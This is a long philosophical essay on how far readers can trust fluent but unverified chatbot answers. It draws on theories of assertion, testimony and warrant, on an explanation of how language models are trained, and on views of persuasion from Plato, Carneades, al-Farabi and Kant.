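# The epistemic status of persuasive but unverified language-model outputs

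## Assertion, assent and warrant

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce factual claims in fluent prose, and people often read these claims without checking them. The epistemic status of such a claim is its standing as a basis for belief, which includes whether a reader who believes it has good grounds to and what attitude suits a reader who has not checked it. Philosophers have studied the same problem in human speech since antiquity, mainly through the concepts of assertion, assent, testimony and warrant. These concepts are somewhat difficult to apply to machine-generated text.

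In an invented example, someone organising a street fair asks a chatbot about the history of markets in a small town. The answer includes the sentence "The town's 1931 charter banned markets on Sundays." It also gives a clause number, the fine for a first offence and a remark about pressure from the local churches, but it cites no source. The organiser then hears the same sentence from the town archivist, who has the charter open on her desk, and later from a stranger at a bus stop, who speaks with complete confidence.

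The sentence can be true, persuasive, warranted or verified, and these are distinct properties. It is true if the charter contained the ban, regardless of who or what produced the sentence. It is persuasive if it tends to produce assent, meaning that people who read it tend to take it to be true. It is warranted for a given person if that person's belief in it would be well founded. It is verified once someone has checked it against evidence independent of the sentence, here the charter, and found that it holds. An output is unverified when neither the reader nor anyone the reader relies on has done this.

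A claim can easily be true or persuasive without being both. Even if the ban was real, an old resident who remembers buying eggs on Sundays may not believe it. If the charter regulated only the sale of livestock, the chatbot's answer is false, but its clause number and fine make it just as persuasive. Persuasiveness does not depend on warrant either. The archivist has excellent grounds but may be so dull that her audience ignores her, while the stranger may convince the whole bus queue with nothing except a good voice. Nor does verification determine whether people are persuaded. A historian can check the sentence against the charter and publish it in a footnote that convinces nobody, and the organiser can print a leaflet based on an answer that nobody has checked.

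Truth and warrant are also distinct. In a stock case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a man tells a friend that he has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it along with everything else in the house. His remark is false, but he had good reason to make it. In another case, someone reads 4.35 off a clock that stopped days ago, and it happens to be 4.35. The chatbot's sentence about the charter could likewise be true by luck. Verification is one of several routes to warrant. Robin Hill points out in Communications of the ACM that people say they know their birthdays because their parents told them.

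### Assertion and assent

An assertion is a speech act that presents a proposition as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. The logician Gottlob Frege stressed the difference between asserting a proposition and merely uttering the words. Someone who says "if it is raining, the shops will be full" utters "it is raining" without claiming that it rains. Guesses and conjectures also present something as true, in a weaker sense, but answerability distinguishes assertions from them. The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce held that people who assert something become liable to social or moral penalties if it turns out false, unless they have a good excuse. Robert Brandom emphasises how an assertion affects the rest of the conversation. On his account, the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises the hearer to claim whatever follows from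 it.

The organiser can ask the archivist how she knows, and she must then show him the page or withdraw the claim. He can ask the stranger the same thing while the stranger is still there. It is disputed whether anyone has the same obligation for the chatbot's sentence, so the neutral word "output" is useful for a declarative statement, or a text made of such statements, that a language model produces.

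Philosophers disagree about how good a speaker's grounds must be for an assertion to be proper. Timothy Williamson argues that the speaker must know what they assert. Part of his evidence comes from lotteries. It seems wrong to tell the owner of a ticket in a large draw that it lost if the odds are your only grounds, even though it almost certainly did lose. Others hold that good justification is enough, so an assertion can be proper even if it is false.

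Experiments disagree about whether ordinary speakers think an assertion must be true or only justified. John Turri asked participants whether Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, should tell a guest that she owns one, and most said no. Kneer tried several wordings, including whether the speaker was permitted to make such a statement, and an overwhelming majority accepted statements that were false but well supported. Marsili and Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which Turri's participants had apparently understood as asking what would serve Maria's aims. When they reworded his stories to ask about obligation, most participants treated justification as enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as unsettled, with the evidence leaning toward justification, which seems fair.

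A hearer assents to a proposition by taking it to be true, however strongly and on whatever ground, so assent covers hunches as well as settled convictions (Kant and later writers divide it more finely). A hearer can understand a proposition without assenting to it. The organiser, for example, can understand what a ban on Sunday markets would be and not yet have a view on whether there was one. Pagin describes the ordinary case numerically. A hearer who takes an utterance as informative raises his credence, his degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, to above 0.5.

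J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, distinguished asserting, which a speaker does in speaking, from convincing, which depends entirely on the hearer's reaction. The archivist asserts the ban whether or not anybody believes her. Likewise, a text can produce belief without anyone having asserted what it contains.

### Testimony and defeaters

Testimony is telling someone something, considered as a source of belief or knowledge for the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses a standard contrast between two speakers. If a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are plainly justified in believing it. If a stranger tells you the same thing and you have no particular reason to doubt it, it is much less clear whether you are justified.

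Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, for thinking the speaker reliable. Otherwise, they argue, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger about whom she knew nothing bad. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may presume that what people tell him is true unless he has a reason not to. They can point to three-year-olds, who learn from their parents without having checked much of their track record, and to the traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel. Jennifer Lackey describes a case that is difficult for non-reductionists, in which someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what appears to be English and seems to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to distrust the notebook, but critics of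 non-reductionism think he would not be justified in believing it.

An unsourced output is somewhat like that notebook. It reads like testimony, and many readers know almost nothing about how its particular sentences were produced. The comparison is imperfect because people have used chatbots for years and have some experience of when they go wrong. Whether outputs count as testimony at all is a separate dispute.

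Both camps agree that a hearer loses his justification if he has an undefeated defeater, which is something that removes or reduces the support for a belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, I believe that a widget is blue because it looks blue, and then learn that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its looking blue no longer gives me much reason to think so. What I learned is an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support a ground gave to a belief without showing the belief to be false. John Pollock distinguished undercutting defeaters from rebutting ones, which are reasons to believe the opposite, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts.

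If the organiser found council minutes from 1932 licensing a weekly Sunday market, they would tend to rebut the claim about the ban. If he learned instead that the archivist had a neighbouring town's charter on her desk, that would undercut her statement. He would then have no more reason to think that Sunday markets were banned, or that they were legal, than he had before he asked her.

Philosophers use "defeater" in two ways. Some count facts that the believer has never heard of. In this sense, the blue light stops me from knowing that the widget is blue, even while I remain justified in believing it. Others count only the believer's own mental states, such as my belief about the light. A reader who doesn't know how chatbots work might therefore be justified in believing an output without knowing that it is true, because facts about its origin would undercut his belief if he learned them.

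### Two accounts of warrant

Warrant is whatever makes a belief well founded, and philosophers disagree about what it depends on. Internalists hold that it depends on reasons the believer could bring to mind on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives a more exact version, on which two people who are exactly alike internally are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this. The leading externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable, or even what the process is.

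Laurence BonJour argues against externalism with the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that this belief is still unjustified. Amia Srinivasan offers a case that supports externalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot name anything he did. Her belief is correct and based on subtle cues that she picked up unconsciously, and Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that her host is racist.

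Many externalists concede something to Norman's critics by requiring both reliability and some condition on the believer's own perspective. This is probably the sensible position, since each pure view has a known weakness. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, credits externalism with explaining why justified beliefs are likely to be true, but faults it for neglecting how things look to the believer.

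For an internalist, whether the organiser is justified in believing the chatbot depends on what he could offer in defence of his belief. The clause number in the answer is a reason, though a poor one if false answers come with clause numbers too. For an externalist, it depends on how often answers of this sort are true, even if the organiser doesn't know the figure. The difficulty is deciding which answers count as the same sort. Elizabeth Fricker objected to treating testimony as one uniform source, because people are far more reliable on some subjects than on others. Chatbots' reliability also varies by subject. A chatbot could be right almost every time about national capitals and much less often about the clauses of small-town charters.

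Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies both standards to the model itself and argues that models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but fail the internalist one. On this view, models transmit information that people have already reasoned out, without having access to the reasons. Hila compares accepting a theorem about infinite numbers because one trusts that the proof is sound with accepting it because one has followed the steps. This account of reliable transmission fits a famous theorem better than a clause that hardly anyone has written about. It also covers only the model, and a reader who goes on to read the charter acquires his own reasons.

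### How a model produces a sentence

How reliable the chatbot is as a source depends on how it works. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write a sentence, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product:

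P(sentence) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

where each factor also depends on whatever text came before the sentence, such as the user's question.

In the first phase of training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, most of it by human authors. At each position they measure the error as −log P(the token that came next). The error is about 0.69 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program slightly adjusts the weights to reduce it.

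Nothing in this calculation refers to the world outside the text. Truth affects the result indirectly, because people write that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they write any rival claim, so the true continuation is also the probable one. This may not happen with the charter. The training text might mention it once or never, but contain many sentences about old charters and Sunday trading, which are enough to make a ban, a clause number and a fine all plausible continuations. Hila observes that the model will also reproduce any errors in the text.

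A high probability also means little by itself. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, note that most models could assign fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They therefore define a model's belief in a claim by its confidence in that claim relative to alternatives, such as 1931 against 1928 or Sundays against Saturdays. But even that comparison starts from the probabilities of words given other words, which can differ from the probability that the charter contained the ban, whereas the speaker in the lottery case knew the actual odds that the claim was true.

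Developers then adjust the model further, in what they call post-training. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, whose scores r predict these choices, typically through the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The target here is approval. Truth counts to the extent that the raters recognise it or take the trouble to look things up. A rater who compares a detailed answer about the charter with a bare admission of ignorance, and who has no charter to hand, may well prefer the detail. Developers can instruct raters to check facts and to favour honest admissions of ignorance, and this helps as far as the raters manage to do it.

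Another method replaces the rater with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final number for a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Correctness then changes the weights directly, which is the closest training comes to rewarding truth itself. The method is limited to what the check can test. Checking only the final number can pass an answer reached through a false step, and a developer who wanted to reward correct statements about an obscure town's market rules would first need a reliable record of those rules.

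All this happens before the organiser types his question. When he does, many chatbots can also search for documents and add them to the text from which the model continues, which is called retrieval, or use tools such as a calculator. If the search finds a scan of the charter, the charter's words affect the probabilities, much as the archivist can glance at her desk. But the search may return the wrong town's charter or a careless local-history page, and the model may still produce a sentence that the document does not support, because it still writes by selecting probable tokens. Similarly, a calculator gives the correct result for the sum the model enters, but the model may enter the wrong sum.

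The chatbot gave the organiser no source for its answer. If he learns that it also ran no search, he knows that the clause number and the fine came from a process that might well have produced them even if the charter had no such clause. This knowledge is an undercutting defeater for any confidence he drew from those details, but it gives him no reason to think that the town allowed Sunday markets.

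## Persuasion and plausibility in Plato, Carneades and al-Farabi

In Athens in the fourth century BC, juries of several hundred citizens decided lawsuits, and the assembly voted on war, after listening to speeches. Teachers of rhetoric charged high fees to show people how to persuade such crowds. Plato, whose teacher Socrates had died after one of these juries convicted him, thought that listeners often gain only a belief when a speaker persuades them. Two later philosophers viewed persuasion more favorably. Carneades, who headed Plato's school, the Academy, in the second century BC, argued that people can live by what is persuasive without knowing anything. Al-Farabi, who worked mostly in Baghdad in the tenth century AD, placed persuasion and certainty on a single scale of assent.

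### Plato on persuasion and true opinion

In Plato's *Gorgias* (454–455), Socrates examines the orator Gorgias's claim that rhetoric produces persuasion. He points out that arithmetic does too, because anyone who teaches it persuades pupils of what he teaches. Gorgias then agrees that learning something differs from believing it, because a belief can be false but there is no false knowledge. Socrates concludes that one kind of persuasion produces belief without knowledge, while another kind, teaching, produces knowledge. He says that orators in court produce only belief, since nobody could teach a crowd about justice in so short a time.

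In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias is proud of how little his art depends on knowledge. His brother is a doctor, and when a patient refuses medicine or surgery, Gorgias persuades him after the doctor has failed. The patient then believes, correctly, that he should have the treatment. But Gorgias concedes that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only among people who know no medicine, and that he needs only a trick for seeming to them to know more than the expert. The same trick would also persuade them to take the wrong medicine. Socrates later compares rhetoric to pastry cooking, and says that a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before a jury of children over who understood food.

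In a courtroom example in the *Phaedrus*, a weak but brave man has beaten up a strong coward and stolen his cloak. The rhetoric teacher Tisias advises both of them to lie. The coward should say that his attacker had help, which hides his cowardice, and the attacker should insist that they were alone and ask how someone so weak could have assaulted someone so strong. The attacker's defence is false, but it sounds likely because weak men seldom attack strong ones. Plato equates the persuasive with the likely here, and explains that things seem likely to most people because they resemble the truth. Socrates adds that whoever knows the truth is best at finding such resemblances, so even a deceiver would do well to learn it.

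The argument in the *Gorgias* shows that belief in general is not knowledge, since some beliefs are false, but it leaves open whether true belief is knowledge. In the dialogue named after him, the young mathematician Theaetetus proposes that it is, and Socrates replies with the example of a jury (201). Lawyers speaking about a robbery or an assault have only as long as the water clock allows, which is too short to teach the jurors what happened but long enough to persuade them. If the lawyers rightly persuade them of something that only an eyewitness could know, the jurors judge correctly but on hearsay and without knowledge, so a correct judgement is not always knowledge.

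Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, noticed that Socrates gives two reasons here that do not fit together well. If the jurors lack knowledge because the water clock limits the speeches, a longer trial could give it to them. If only an eyewitness can know about a robbery, no trial could, however long, and neither could a patient teacher. This does not undermine Socrates' conclusion, which requires only one case of true judgement without knowledge, and either reason supplies one. The restriction to eyewitnesses is harder to accept. Most philosophers who write about testimony today would say that a juror can know about a robbery from a reliable witness.

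In the *Meno* (97–98), Plato says more about what true opinion lacks. A man who knows the road to Larissa can lead others there, and so can a man who has never made the journey but has the right opinion about which road it is. Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does, and Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary craftsman, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless they were tied down. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, but they tend to escape from the mind until a person ties them down by working out why they are true. They then become lasting knowledge.

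An earlier scene in the *Meno* shows what tying down might involve. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area, which is eight square feet. The boy suggests four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen. He then tries three, which gives nine. Socrates draws a square on the diagonal of the original one, and the boy counts four triangles in it, each half the original square, or two square feet. The boy now has the right answer, but Socrates says that the boy's opinions are still like a dream, and that he will have knowledge once someone has asked him the same questions many times and in different ways.

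This account suits geometry better than roads. The boy can work out why the square on the diagonal has twice the area, but it is unclear what reason a traveller could work out for this road going to Larissa. He differs from the other man in having been there, which makes him more like the eyewitness in the *Theaetetus* than like the boy. Plato may have been aware of the difficulty. Socrates calls his explanation a conjecture, though he adds that if he knows anything, he knows that right opinion and knowledge are different.

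For Plato, a belief produced only by persuasion rests on the speaker's skill or on how closely his story resembles the truth. A better speaker can dislodge it, even if it is true. In the *Timaeus*, Plato distinguishes true opinion from understanding partly by their response to persuasion, which can change true opinion but not understanding.

### Carneades' three grades of persuasive impression

Plato was confident that knowledge is within reach, but Arcesilaus, who became head of the Academy around 267 BC, turned the school towards scepticism. *Arcesilaus* (Thorsrud, 2018) sets out the argument that Cicero attributes to him: it is rash and shameful to assent to what is false or unknown, and nothing can be known, so one should withhold assent from everything. But if Arcesilaus believed these premises, he was rash by his own standard, since he could not know them either.

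Carneades' main opponents were the Stoics, who held that a wise person assents only to impressions that guarantee their own truth. An impression is the way something appears to someone, for instance that there is a snake on the floor. The Stoics called an impression cataleptic if it comes from a real thing, matches it, and is of a kind that could not have come from anything unreal. The Academics attacked the last condition. Two eggs can look exactly alike, dreams can seem real to the dreamer, and a visitor who is sure he is looking at Cotta could be looking at an identical twin he has never heard of. If a false impression can always match a true one, no impression guarantees its own truth. A wise Stoic would then have to withhold all assent or make do with mere opinion.

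Carneades inherited this quarrel, but he is very hard to interpret, partly because he wrote nothing. According to *Living in Doubt* (Obdrzalek, 2006), his pupil Clitomachus reportedly filled 400 books with his teachings, all now lost, and confessed that he had never found out what Carneades believed. The fullest surviving account of the persuasive impression is in *Against the Logicians* by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of a rival school who wrote more than three centuries later.

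According to Sextus, Carneades held that an impression is true or false in relation to its object, and either appears true or does not to the person who has it. A persuasive impression (*pithanon*) is one that appears true, whether or not it is. Some persuasive impressions are too faint to lead anyone to assent, because the object is small or far away or the observer has weak eyes. Carneades' criterion, or standard for action, begins with impressions that vividly appear true.

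Impressions come linked like a chain, so a person who sees Socrates also sees his height, his ragged cloak, the people around him and the light. For the second grade, none of these may appear false or draw him away from the thought that this is Socrates, and his trust is then greater. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose fever from a fast pulse together with a high temperature, thirst and flushing, since any one symptom could mislead. To reach the third grade, a person must also examine the circumstances one by one, asking whether his eyesight is sound, the air clear and the distance moderate, and whether he is awake and in his right mind. Sextus compares this to the way citizens examined candidates before letting them take office.

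Sextus illustrates thorough testing with a man who sees a coil of rope in an unlit room. He takes it for a snake and jumps over it, acting on an impression that is persuasive but false. When he turns back to look again, it does not move, which inclines him to think it isn't a snake. But he remembers that snakes go stiff in winter, so its stillness fits a cold snake as well as a rope. He prods it with a stick, and when it still does not move, he assents to the view that it is not a snake. His memory of cold snakes is the most instructive step because it is an undercutting defeater for what the stillness had suggested.

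The grades guard against different kinds of error. A vivid impression rests only on how things strike a person, and any conflicting impression can overturn it. An impression of the second grade rests on agreement with the rest of what he perceives and believes. He has looked for contrary evidence and found none, but he may have made the whole search in bad light, and learning this would undercut the impression. Most of the third-grade checks, such as those on eyesight and air, test for this sort of fault. Even a thoroughly tested impression can be false, since good light would not reveal that Cotta has a twin.

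Agreement with other impressions can also mislead. Sextus tells how Menelaus, sailing home from Troy with a phantom that he took for his wife Helen, landed on the island of Pharos and met the real Helen. His impression of her was true, but he rejected it because he was sure, wrongly, that he had left Helen on the ship. He behaved sensibly by Carneades' standard, because the impression conflicted with what he already believed.

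How thoroughly a person should test an impression depends on what is at stake and how much time he has. Sextus says that people question one witness in a small matter and several in a larger one, and that in the most important matters they examine each witness against what the others say. A man running from enemies who thinks he sees more of them waiting in a ditch turns away at once without checking. In Sextus's account, Carneades thus treated persuasiveness as a matter of degree, which a person can raise by his own effort, whereas Gorgias' patients received it from a speaker. Another of Sextus's books puts the tested impression second and the uncontradicted one third. Obdrzalek prefers the reverse order, used here, reasonably enough, because agreement may come by itself, while testing takes deliberate work.

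### The charge of inaction

The Stoics replied that Academic scepticism made life impossible, a charge known as *apraxia*, or inaction. They argued that without impressions that guarantee their own truth, a person has no standard for choosing between courses of action. They also argued that he cannot act without assent, since in Stoic theory human action requires assent to an impression. Someone who withheld assent from everything would never eat, because he would never agree that the thing in front of him was bread.

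Carneades answered the first part with the persuasive impression, which gives people something to choose by. He answered the second by distinguishing two ways of withholding assent. In a passage preserved by Cicero, Clitomachus explains that a wise person may refuse ever to commit himself fully to a claim and still follow what is persuasive, answering yes or no when questioned. If such a person boards a ship for a voyage of about four miles, with a good crew and calm weather, he expects to arrive and plans accordingly, but he does not claim to know that he will.

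Scholars disagree about what this weaker response commits him to. *Pithanon* comes from the Greek verb for persuading and ordinarily means "convincing". Michael Frede, Richard Bett and Burnyeat, who differ on much else, all hold that Carneades meant no more than that. Frede distinguishes taking something to be true for a reason from going along with an impression. On his reading, people sometimes look more closely before they act, but only because it takes more to get them to act in those cases. They need not think the closer look has made their impression more likely to be true. This reading fits well with the sceptic's refusal to assent.

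Obdrzalek argues that if "persuasive" means only "apt to make someone act", Carneades' reply to the Stoics is worthless. A criterion should help people decide which impressions to act on, but on this reading, people who follow persuasive impressions are only doing what they would have done anyway. Animals do that too, so the reply doesn't explain how a sceptic's conduct differs from an animal's, which is what the Stoics wanted to know. The reading also leaves the purpose of Carneades' tests unclear. Obdrzalek asks why a person should check whether the air is clear, instead of dancing a jig, unless he thinks clear air makes it more likely that his eyes are right. She concludes that a persuasive impression is one that a person judges, on evidence, to be probably true.

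Obdrzalek argues that the Greeks understood that some outcomes are likelier than others, though she grants her opponents' possible objection that they had no theory of probability. She notes that they played dice and set the interest on loans to merchant ships according to the danger of the voyage. She also cites Sextus's complaint that the Academics are convinced that it is more *pithanon* that a thing they call good is good than that it is not. If *pithanon* meant only "persuasive", Sextus would be accusing them merely of being persuaded that one claim is more persuasive than the other.

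She admits a difficulty with her reading. Sextus reports Carneades as saying that people should not distrust persuasive impressions because a few are false, since most are true. Carneades needs that claim if persuasiveness is to count as evidence. But he has also argued that any impression may be false, and the claim that most persuasive ones are true is itself only an impression. He cannot support it with further impressions without arguing in a circle. He might answer that persuasive impressions only need to be mostly true, whether or not he can prove that they are, which would be a form of the externalism that Goldman defended much later. Obdrzalek objects that the Academics had not allowed the Stoics this kind of defence when they demanded that a man rule out Cotta's twin.

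The examples support different readings. Frede's reading fits the ditch, where the fugitive reacts before he can weigh anything. His flight does not show that he thinks an ambush likely, since avoiding an empty ditch does him little harm and entering one where enemies are hiding may get him killed. The rope is much harder to explain in this way, because the danger is past and the man goes back and prods it to find out what is true. It seems best to say that people can act on a persuasive impression without taking it to be probable, but that the higher grades make sense only if testing is a guide to truth. Thorsrud suggests another way out of the sceptic's difficulty. He reads Arcesilaus as accepting principles provisionally, using them as a basis for further inquiry without believing them, and he thinks that a similar account may fit Carneades.

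### Al-Farabi's ranking of assent

Al-Farabi, whom Arabic writers called the Second Master after Aristotle, learned logic from a syllabus that went back to the late schools of Alexandria. It counted rhetoric and poetry as branches of logic alongside demonstration, which is argument from premises known to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Farabi's Philosophy of Logic and Language*, he believed Plato was the first to distinguish demonstrative methods from rhetorical and dialectical ones, but thought Aristotle was the first to write down rules for them.

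In his *Book of Demonstration*, al-Farabi defines assent as a conviction that a thing outside the mind is as one judges it to be. The judgement may be right or wrong. Demonstration produces certainty, which is perfect assent and is possible only when the judgement is true. Dialectic, which is debate from widely accepted premises, produces at best assent that is nearly certain. Rhetoric produces the assent furthest from certainty, which he calls the acquiescence of the soul, in which the mind comes to rest on a view.

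Al-Farabi set the bar for certainty very high. He wrote a short treatise on its conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Farabi's Psychology and Epistemology* gives in a restatement by Deborah Black. A person is absolutely certain of a proposition if:

1. she believes it;
2. it is true;
3. she knows that it is true;
4. it is impossible for it not to be true;
5. there is no time at which it can be false;
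6. the first five conditions hold essentially and not by accident.

The proposition that three is an odd number can meet all six conditions. The proposition that a certain man is at home fails the fourth and fifth, because he could have gone out and eventually will. Black explains in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Fārābī ii. Logic* that al-Farabi also recognised a non-necessary certainty, which holds only at a particular time. Someone looking at the man in his kitchen might have this kind of certainty until the man left the house, whereas nothing could ever defeat the certainty that three is odd.

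Al-Farabi requires someone who is certain to believe both that the matter cannot be otherwise and that her belief about it cannot be otherwise, and so on without end. Black (2006), in *Knowledge (‘ilm) and Certitude (yaqīn) in al-Fārābī's Epistemology*, finds an early form of reliabilism in his account. She argues that the third condition tends to undermine this reliabilism by requiring people to know that they know, which reliabilists do not require.

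The source of a premise's authority matters in dialectic. The *Book of Dialectic*, translated in DiPasquale's *Alfarabi's Kitāb al-Jadal* (2019), says that people accept common opinions without testing them, as they accept a trusted person's report of something they have not seen. An opinion from one person or group is "received", and one that everybody shares is "generally accepted". Hearers accept a report more readily when more people make it and when they trust those people more, and general agreement is the strongest support that trust in opinion can provide.

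The certainty of a premise does not come from agreement. People who see for themselves that a whole is greater than its part do not become any surer when they hear that everyone else thinks so. But someone could also believe it because everyone else does. In al-Farabi's view, that person would be right only by accident, since he would have accepted a popular falsehood just as readily. Two people can therefore believe the same sentence, one through insight and the other through common opinion. This recalls Plato's two travellers, who give the same directions to Larissa.

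A generally accepted claim may also be partly false without anyone noticing, because people see that something holds in many cases and accept it as holding in all of them. Two such generalisations may even contradict each other. Taken strictly, the English proverbs "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" give opposite predictions about how well an assembly will draft a law. Al-Farabi describes three results of such a conflict. Two people who each notice only one of the premises disagree. A person who notices first one and then the other keeps changing his mind, and a person who feels the force of both at once falls into perplexity.

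Objections can expose mistaken beliefs, but al-Farabi doubted that people can raise enough objections to their own views, so they need opponents. In a formal debate, one person defends a thesis while the other asks him to grant premises one at a time, hiding where they lead, and then assembles them into a refutation. Winning such a debate does not prove the winner right, since he may just be better at arguing. But al-Farabi thought that generations of argument, including argument between rivals who wanted only to win, had gradually separated the true part of common opinions from the false. He remarks that people see through a sophist's premises fairly quickly, since these only seem to be generally accepted, but that errors in premises everyone does accept last much longer because so many people vouch for them.

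The acquiescence that rhetoric produces has a weaker basis, either premises that a particular audience will grant or the audience's trust in a particular speaker. A hearer can therefore lose it on discovering that the speaker is unreliable, or on hearing an equally appealing speech for the other side. However, al-Farabi thought that rhetoric was not only for flatterers. Scholars now think that a surviving Latin essay translates the prologue to his lost commentary on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. In it he observes that a doctor deciding how to treat a particular patient, or a farmer deciding how to get more from a particular field, cannot be giving a demonstration, because demonstrations concern universal truths. Their reasoning must therefore count as rhetorical. Plato had used the doctor as his example of someone who, unlike the orator, has knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes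 that much of what our most respected experts do would count as rhetoric on al-Farabi's scheme.

The ranks are less distinct in practice than in the definition. The *Book of Dialectic* uses the word for acquiescence when it describes how people adopt common opinions, which are the materials of dialectic. Al-Farabi also concedes there that at first nobody can tell premises that are certain from those that are generally accepted, and that people mistake mere beliefs for certainties. Someone at the lowest rank may therefore feel as sure as someone at the highest.

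### Defect, guide or lower rank

Suppose a jury correctly convicts a man of robbery on the word of one honest eyewitness. Plato would say that the jurors have a true opinion but not knowledge, and that another eloquent speech would only persuade them further. He considers persuasion without teaching defective because it works equally well for truth and falsehood. He does not object to people acting on a true opinion, but he worries that the jurors have nothing to keep them from losing theirs when the next speaker argues otherwise. Immanuel Kant later drew a related distinction between persuasion and conviction.

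Carneades would have jurors test the evidence more thoroughly when more depends on the verdict. One witness might be enough for a stolen cloak, but a serious charge calls for several, each checked against the others. Jurors who have done this can do no better. They may still be wrong, but so may the eyewitness, who could have mistaken the robber for his twin. Carneades treats persuasion as a practical guide, to be judged by how well a person has tested it.

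In al-Farabi's scheme, the jurors assent, just as a geometer who has followed a proof does, but their assent ranks lower because it depends on what someone else saw. He is still close to Plato, because he holds that more witnesses would strengthen the jurors' assent but never make it certain, since certainty does not rest on anyone's word. But al-Farabi also held that everyone starts with common opinions, and that nobody reaches philosophy without first learning to argue for and against them.

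## Opinion, conviction and acceptance from Kant to the present

Plato thought of persuasion mainly as something a speaker does to an audience. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant used the word for the mistake of treating one's own private reason for believing something as a reason for everyone. He contrasted persuasion with conviction and divided assent into opining, believing and knowing. The Victorian theologian John Henry Newman denied that assent has degrees. Philosophers today disagree about how little a belief requires, and many distinguish believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for action or further reasoning.

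### Kant's grades of assent

According to Kant, every assent has causes in the mind of the person who judges, and it may also rest on grounds that concern the thing judged. An assent is objectively sufficient if those grounds would be enough for anyone who can reason. Kant hardly explains subjective sufficiency, which he considered easy to understand, but the simplest reading is that the person assents firmly. Someone who opines is aware that his assent is insufficient in both ways. Someone who believes, in Kant's sense, assents firmly but recognises that his objective grounds are insufficient. Someone who knows has an assent sufficient in both ways.

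Kant says that even to hold an opinion, a person must know at least something that connects it with the truth, since otherwise he is only playing with ideas. He allows no opinions in mathematics, where people should either know or refrain from judging. He also allows none about whether an action is morally permissible, because people must know this before they act.

Kant's main example of belief is a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor treats the patient for consumption, the likeliest explanation he can find for the symptoms, while admitting that another doctor might judge better. Kant calls this pragmatic belief. He also recognises beliefs that call for no action, such as his own belief that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited, on which he would bet everything he had if the question could be settled. A third kind is belief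 in God, which he thinks a moral life requires. A person with this belief should say "I am morally certain" and not "it is morally certain", because the certainty depends on his own moral commitment. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager*, argues that translators should call this third kind "faith", and that Kant considered it as certain as knowledge.

Silva (2025), in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, reports a reading of Kant on which a person must assent when he has sufficient objective grounds, but has direct control over his assent when his grounds fall short. Kant's logic lectures describe a shopkeeper who works out that he owes more than he owns. He would love to doubt it, but he can't, because he is sure of his arithmetic.

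### Persuasion and its two tests

Kant taught logic from a textbook by Georg Friedrich Meier that contrasted conviction with persuasion. Mileti Nardo (2025), in *Kant on the Feeling of Certainty*, quotes Meier's definition of persuasion as the error of imagining that we are convinced when we are not. Meier blamed this error on prejudice, haste, ignorance of logic and never having experienced real conviction. Kant defined persuasion by the ground of the judgement, which lies only in the persuaded person, though he takes it to lie in the object.

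Suppose a father thinks his daughter is the best pianist in a competition. He mentions her touch and timing, but he believes it because she is his daughter. He may be right, since persuasion can be true. But persuasion feels just like conviction, so he cannot tell which he has from how sure he is.

Kant therefore proposes an external test of whether the same grounds have the same effect on other people. True judgements agree with their object, so true judgements about the same object must agree with one another. When people with different characters reach the same judgement, we can reasonably presume that their agreement rests on the object. If the father describes his daughter's touch and timing to the other parents and none of them can hear it, he has some reason to suspect that his judgement is valid only for him. Kant specifies that this test can detect persuasion but cannot produce conviction.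 *Some Remarks about the Difference between Überzeugung and Überredung* (Martinez, 2023) connects the test with Kant's later defence of free expression. People who cannot tell others what they think have lost their means of finding out which of their judgements are merely private.

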